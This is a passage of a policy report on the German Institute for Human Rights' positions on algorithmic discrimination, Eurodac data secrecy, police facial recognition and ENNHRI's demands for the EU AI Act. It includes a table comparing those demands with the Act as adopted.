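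Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, for example by using a hiring program that deducts points from every woman. It is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient reason. The driver's case fits indirect discrimination better, assuming that every driver had to pass the same check. In court, a company can defend a neutral rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim, such as stopping drivers from sharing accounts, by proportionate means. The law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination.

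Algorithms can blur this line, because a program that isn't given an applicant's sex may still infer it from other data. *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme* (Öktem 2021), which the institute published, cites press reports about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped. The tool had marked down applications containing the word "women's". That word is so closely tied to sex that a court might well call the result direct discrimination, even though nobody had programmed the tool to prefer men.

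### The Eurodac objection of October 2025

The institute's newest statement with a known date is its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des nationalen Rechts*, an opinion of 10 October 2025 for the Bundestag's interior committee on the bill that adapts German law to the EU's asylum reform. Most of it concerns detention and border procedures, but a short passage near the end deals with Eurodac, the EU database of asylum seekers' fingerprints and other personal data.

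Under the reform, authorities screen new arrivals and can mark someone in Eurodac as a threat to internal security. The bill would have let Germany refuse to tell people whether they had been marked. According to the bill's notes, they would not learn that the authorities were withholding something. The institute objected that these people could not have the entry checked, or apply to have it corrected or deleted.

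The institute's argument starts with the security assessment behind the mark, which relies heavily on automated searches of the EU's large databases, those of Europol and Interpol, and national records, including intelligence files. A hit may rest on wrong or outdated data, and authoritarian governments have used Interpol to pursue their opponents abroad. The consequences can include covert surveillance, stricter detention and the rejection of an asylum claim. Courts can rarely examine the entry if the police act in secret, and data protection authorities only check samples. The institute concluded that the blanket rule clearly conflicted with Article 23 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows limits on the right to information only with specific compensating safeguards.

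The institute recommended deleting the blanket secrecy rule, but it allowed for the risk that telling a terrorism suspect about the mark would warn him. As an alternative, it offered section 57 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which it said takes enough account of security. Under that section, an authority may withhold information, but it must document its reasons and normally tell the person that it has refused. The person can then turn to the federal data protection commissioner. The institute's objection is hard to dismiss because it is only to blanket secrecy. It is unclear whether the Bundestag changed the clause in response.

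Such database searches need not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI system's risk score, because a person who doesn't know about a score can't challenge it either.

In the same opinion, the institute seeks a new task under EU law. The asylum reform requires each member state to set up an independent mechanism to monitor fundamental rights during screening and border procedures, and the EU regulation expressly names national human rights institutions as candidates. The institute and Germany's National Agency for the Prevention of Torture had jointly applied to the interior ministry for the role. The institute is not known to have made a comparable public application for Article 77 status, and it would have had less basis for one because Article 77 does not mention human rights institutions.

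### Police data and facial recognition

Two of the institute's publications deal with the police. *Risiken rassistischer Diskriminierung durch polizeiliche Datenverarbeitung*, by Töpfer, examines the risk that police data processing leads to racial discrimination, and expressly gives the institute's view. Töpfer has worked at the institute on policing, intelligence services and data protection since 2012.

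*Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung*, by Töpfer and Kleemann, sets out the constitutional, human rights and EU requirements that lawmakers must observe if they want to regulate police facial recognition by statute. Its subtitle calls facial recognition a "Risikotechnologie" (risky technology), but the paper starts from the question of what a lawful statute would have to contain, a fairly different approach from ENNHRI's call for bans.

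Both subjects became urgent in 2026. Police in several Länder already use automated data analysis, and federal bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) argues that the bills don't prevent officers looking for a few suspects from searching everybody's data, and that they leave questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies unanswered. Rohrbach works for Amnesty International, so this is not the institute's position. Searches have found no statement by the institute on these bills.

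The case for such powers is about security. The internet industry association eco, which considers biometric searches of the internet highly problematic, reports that the notes to a draft combining them with data analysis cite a worsening threat from terrorism and from serious and organised crime. The authorities want to identify and locate people and to connect suspects with offences. These aims are legitimate, but they don't settle Rohrbach's complaint about how many uninvolved people the police may search through to achieve them.

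### The 2021 paper on algorithmic decisions

Öktem's June 2021 paper is the broadest of the institute's known texts on AI. It appeared two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Because it predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, it covers systems that sort, score and predict, but not general-purpose models. Öktem bases the recommendations on reports and resolutions of UN bodies.

The paper borrows a distinction from the German government's Data Ethics Commission between three roles a system can play in an official decision. It can give an official a figure to consider alongside other information, produce a result that leaves the official little real choice, or decide without any human involvement. The second case is easy to overlook because an official still signs the decision.

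Öktem is concerned with algorithms that affect people's rights, such as those that help decide who receives a state benefit or who may apply for a public job. A system that removes faulty parts from a conveyor belt is of little concern to her. She considers the rights to privacy and non-discrimination most at risk, and expects violations of these to lead to violations of other rights. People who fear that cameras will identify them may stay away from a demonstration. Airport gates that fail to recognise some travellers because of their skin colour or sex exclude them from automated border control.

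She also says that algorithms can help doctors read X-rays, find students who need help before they drop out, and reduce discrimination if decisions rest on objective criteria. She is sceptical because the data come from a society in which people already discriminate. If a company mostly hired men in the past, a system that learns from its files may rate men as better candidates.

The paper is less convincing about social media. Öktem writes that users see only news similar to what they have already viewed and come to believe that everyone thinks as they do, but she offers no evidence for this.

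Her recommendations to states are more concrete:

- Authorities should assess the effects on human rights before they develop or buy a system, and regularly while they use it. They could begin with pilot projects under independent supervision.
- These assessments should look for discrimination, both in the data and in the substitutes for protected characteristics that a system may have learned.
- The people affected should have a say during development, purchase and use.
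- Citizens should know when an algorithm plays a part in a decision about them, what logic it follows and where humans are involved.
- They must be able to challenge the decision, and some person or organisation must always be legally responsible for it.
- States should regulate companies as well, and give independent supervisory authorities the power to check systems. If a check finds a high risk of discrimination, nobody should use the system.

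Companies often object to transparency because it would expose their trade secrets. Öktem largely avoids this conflict by asking that experts be able to trace how a system works, partly so that they can help the courts. She does not demand that companies publish their code, which few people could understand anyway and which might be legally problematic to publish. The confidentiality rules in Article 77 reflect a similar compromise.

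The paper also supports the institute's case under Article 77, because Öktem counts preventing discrimination by private employers among a state's human rights duties. She recommends either creating new supervisory authorities or giving existing ones new tasks, but does not propose the institute for this role.

### Equal treatment reform and AI in migration offices

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), the main law against discrimination in work and everyday business. The ministries responsible for family affairs and justice issued a draft on 13 April 2026. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, was among the organisations that responded, with its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026). In November, Lorch and Streitbörger criticised the draft for leaving out algorithmic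 discrimination altogether. Neither text represents the institute's position, and it is unconfirmed whether the institute submitted its own opinion.

The institute's view of the 2026 draft law on AI in migration administration is also unconfirmed, but its earlier texts suggest where it might object. Öktem accepts that algorithms can handle large amounts of data and find people who are entitled to support. But she also cites a warning by the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty that when offices automate to save time and money, people with rights can turn into mere applicants administered by machines. The Eurodac opinion suggests a second likely objection, because it requires that migrants be able to find out about and correct the data on which a decision is based. Neither point would rule out software that translates letters or sorts incoming mail.

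### Disability and children's rights

What the institute's two monitoring bodies have said about AI is also unconfirmed. The conventions they monitor apply to AI, and Öktem names the disability convention as especially relevant because of its rules on discrimination and participation. The following account therefore describes what the two bodies can draw on in the treaties, not positions they have taken.

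Article 9 of the UN disability convention requires states to make information and communication technologies accessible, and calls on them to promote accessible design early, when it costs least. This partly answers the complaint about the burden on companies, since building a test that works with a screen reader is usually cheaper than fixing one later. Article 5 prohibits discrimination, and Article 27 extends this to recruitment. A hiring system that marks down slow answers could conflict with both. Article 4 also obliges states to promote assistive technology, so a consistent position would have to include support for AI that describes images to blind people or captions speech for deaf people. Such tools often need cameras and microphones, so the right to privacy under Article 22 is also relevant.

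For children, the harder conflict is between protection and participation. Article 16 of the UN children's rights convention protects their privacy, and the convention's UN committee called on states in a 2021 general comment to ban profiling children for commercial purposes. Article 19 requires states to protect children from violence and abuse. But children also have the right to a say in matters that affect them (Article 12), to free expression (Article 13) and to information from the media (Article 17). A strict age limit for an online service would shield younger children from some harm but shut them out of their classmates' conversations. The service would probably also have to collect more data on everyone to enforce the limit.

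The AI Act has few rules written specifically for children. *Kinderrechte und KI*, a paper from the German children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, identifies two kinds of provision that could still help protect them: the Act's references to people who are vulnerable because of their age, and its references to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A monitoring body could use both, but the charity's interpretation does not bind the institute.

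### What ENNHRI asked for in the AI Act

In its members' common position of 2023, ENNHRI welcomed the coming AI Act as an ambitious law that could better protect fundamental rights, and recommended improvements. In November 2023, ENNHRI and Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, followed up with key recommendations (Equinet and ENNHRI, 2023) and a joint statement on the trilogue, the final negotiations between the EU institutions. The two networks spoke for more than 60 public authorities in over 40 European states.

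The networks' first concern was a late change to the definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed that every system for a listed use should count as high-risk, but the negotiators wanted to exempt systems that posed no significant risk. This would spare companies the cost of full compliance for minor tools. The networks objected that companies would decide whether their own systems were exempt, although they knew little about fundamental rights and had an incentive to understate the risks. The European Parliament's legal service had also criticised the exemption.

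Their second major demand was that all public and private users of a high-risk system should assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. They argued that the risk depends on how an organisation uses a system, which the provider cannot fully foresee. Some negotiators wanted to limit the duty to the public sector and have a separate EU law on supply chains cover companies. The networks replied that this law required less information and that companies were also a major source of discrimination by AI.

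The adopted AI Act met some of these demands, but only in part. The Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025) reproduces the Act's text with its recitals.

| Demand | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Every system for a listed use is high-risk | Rejected. Providers can exempt systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people |
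| All users assess effects on fundamental rights, with input from equality bodies and human rights institutions | Partly met. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. Outside input is voluntary |
| Human rights institutions can complain without naming a victim, also to the EU's AI Office | Partly met. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but only companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about it to the AI Office |
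| Access to the AI Office's documents on general-purpose models | Rejected |
| Independent vetting of all general-purpose models | Rejected. Providers must test only models that pose systemic risks |
| Ban on predictive policing | Partly met. The ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Full bans on biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and live facial recognition in public | Partly met. All three bans have exceptions, for example for police searches for suspects in serious crimes |

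Under the limits on impact assessments, a city administration that used AI to screen the blind applicant from the earlier example would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private company would not.

The networks got the separate ban on predictive policing they had asked for, but without most of its substance. They had warned that human review is not enough, because people tend to trust a computer's prediction, and the police then send more patrols to groups they already watch closely. The Act nevertheless permits systems that support an officer's own assessment, provided this assessment rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Legislators accepted the security argument here and in the exceptions for live facial recognition, which the networks considered neither necessary nor proportionate.

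Article 77 was already in the draft as Article 64. The networks wanted to extend its right of access to the AI Office's files, and they wanted funding for equality bodies and human rights institutions so that these could cooperate meaningfully with regulators. They got neither. The Act requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities adequate resources but has no similar requirement for Article 77 bodies.

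The German institute's role in this work is unclear. The joint statement does not name it, and the networks mention national work on facial recognition only in the Netherlands and France. As a member, the institute could presumably comment on drafts, but that does not show that it wrote or shaped any particular demand.

ENNHRI and Equinet also addressed the Council of Europe while it was negotiating its own treaty on AI. Their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called for robust and independent oversight. The final treaty requires independent and impartial oversight with adequate powers and resources, but lets each state choose the body.

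### The 2026 amendments and the question of money

When the Commission proposed sending Article 77 requests through market surveillance authorities, Ireland's human rights and equality commission, IHREC, objected. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, IHREC warned of avoidable friction, delay and possible refusals before a body had seen any documents. IHREC wrote that its views drew on its exchanges with ENNHRI and Equinet, but it sent the letter only on its own behalf. Whether ENNHRI took a formal position on the amendments is unconfirmed.

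EU legislators kept the indirect route, but the duties that paragraph 1a places on the authorities partly address IHREC's concern. The change also helps companies, which can deal with one regulator instead of separate requests from several bodies.

Money remains a problem even for institutions with the right of access, which could obtain a provider's technical file and have no staff who can read it. In its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules*, IHREC said it was by definition an Article 77 body but stressed that it would need adequate funds, technical means and staff for the work. Agence Europe's *National human rights institutions concerned about erosion of civic and democratic space* covers ENNHRI's June 2026 report, for which most of the network's members in the EU described growing difficulties, including a lack of resources and poor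 follow-up to their recommendations.
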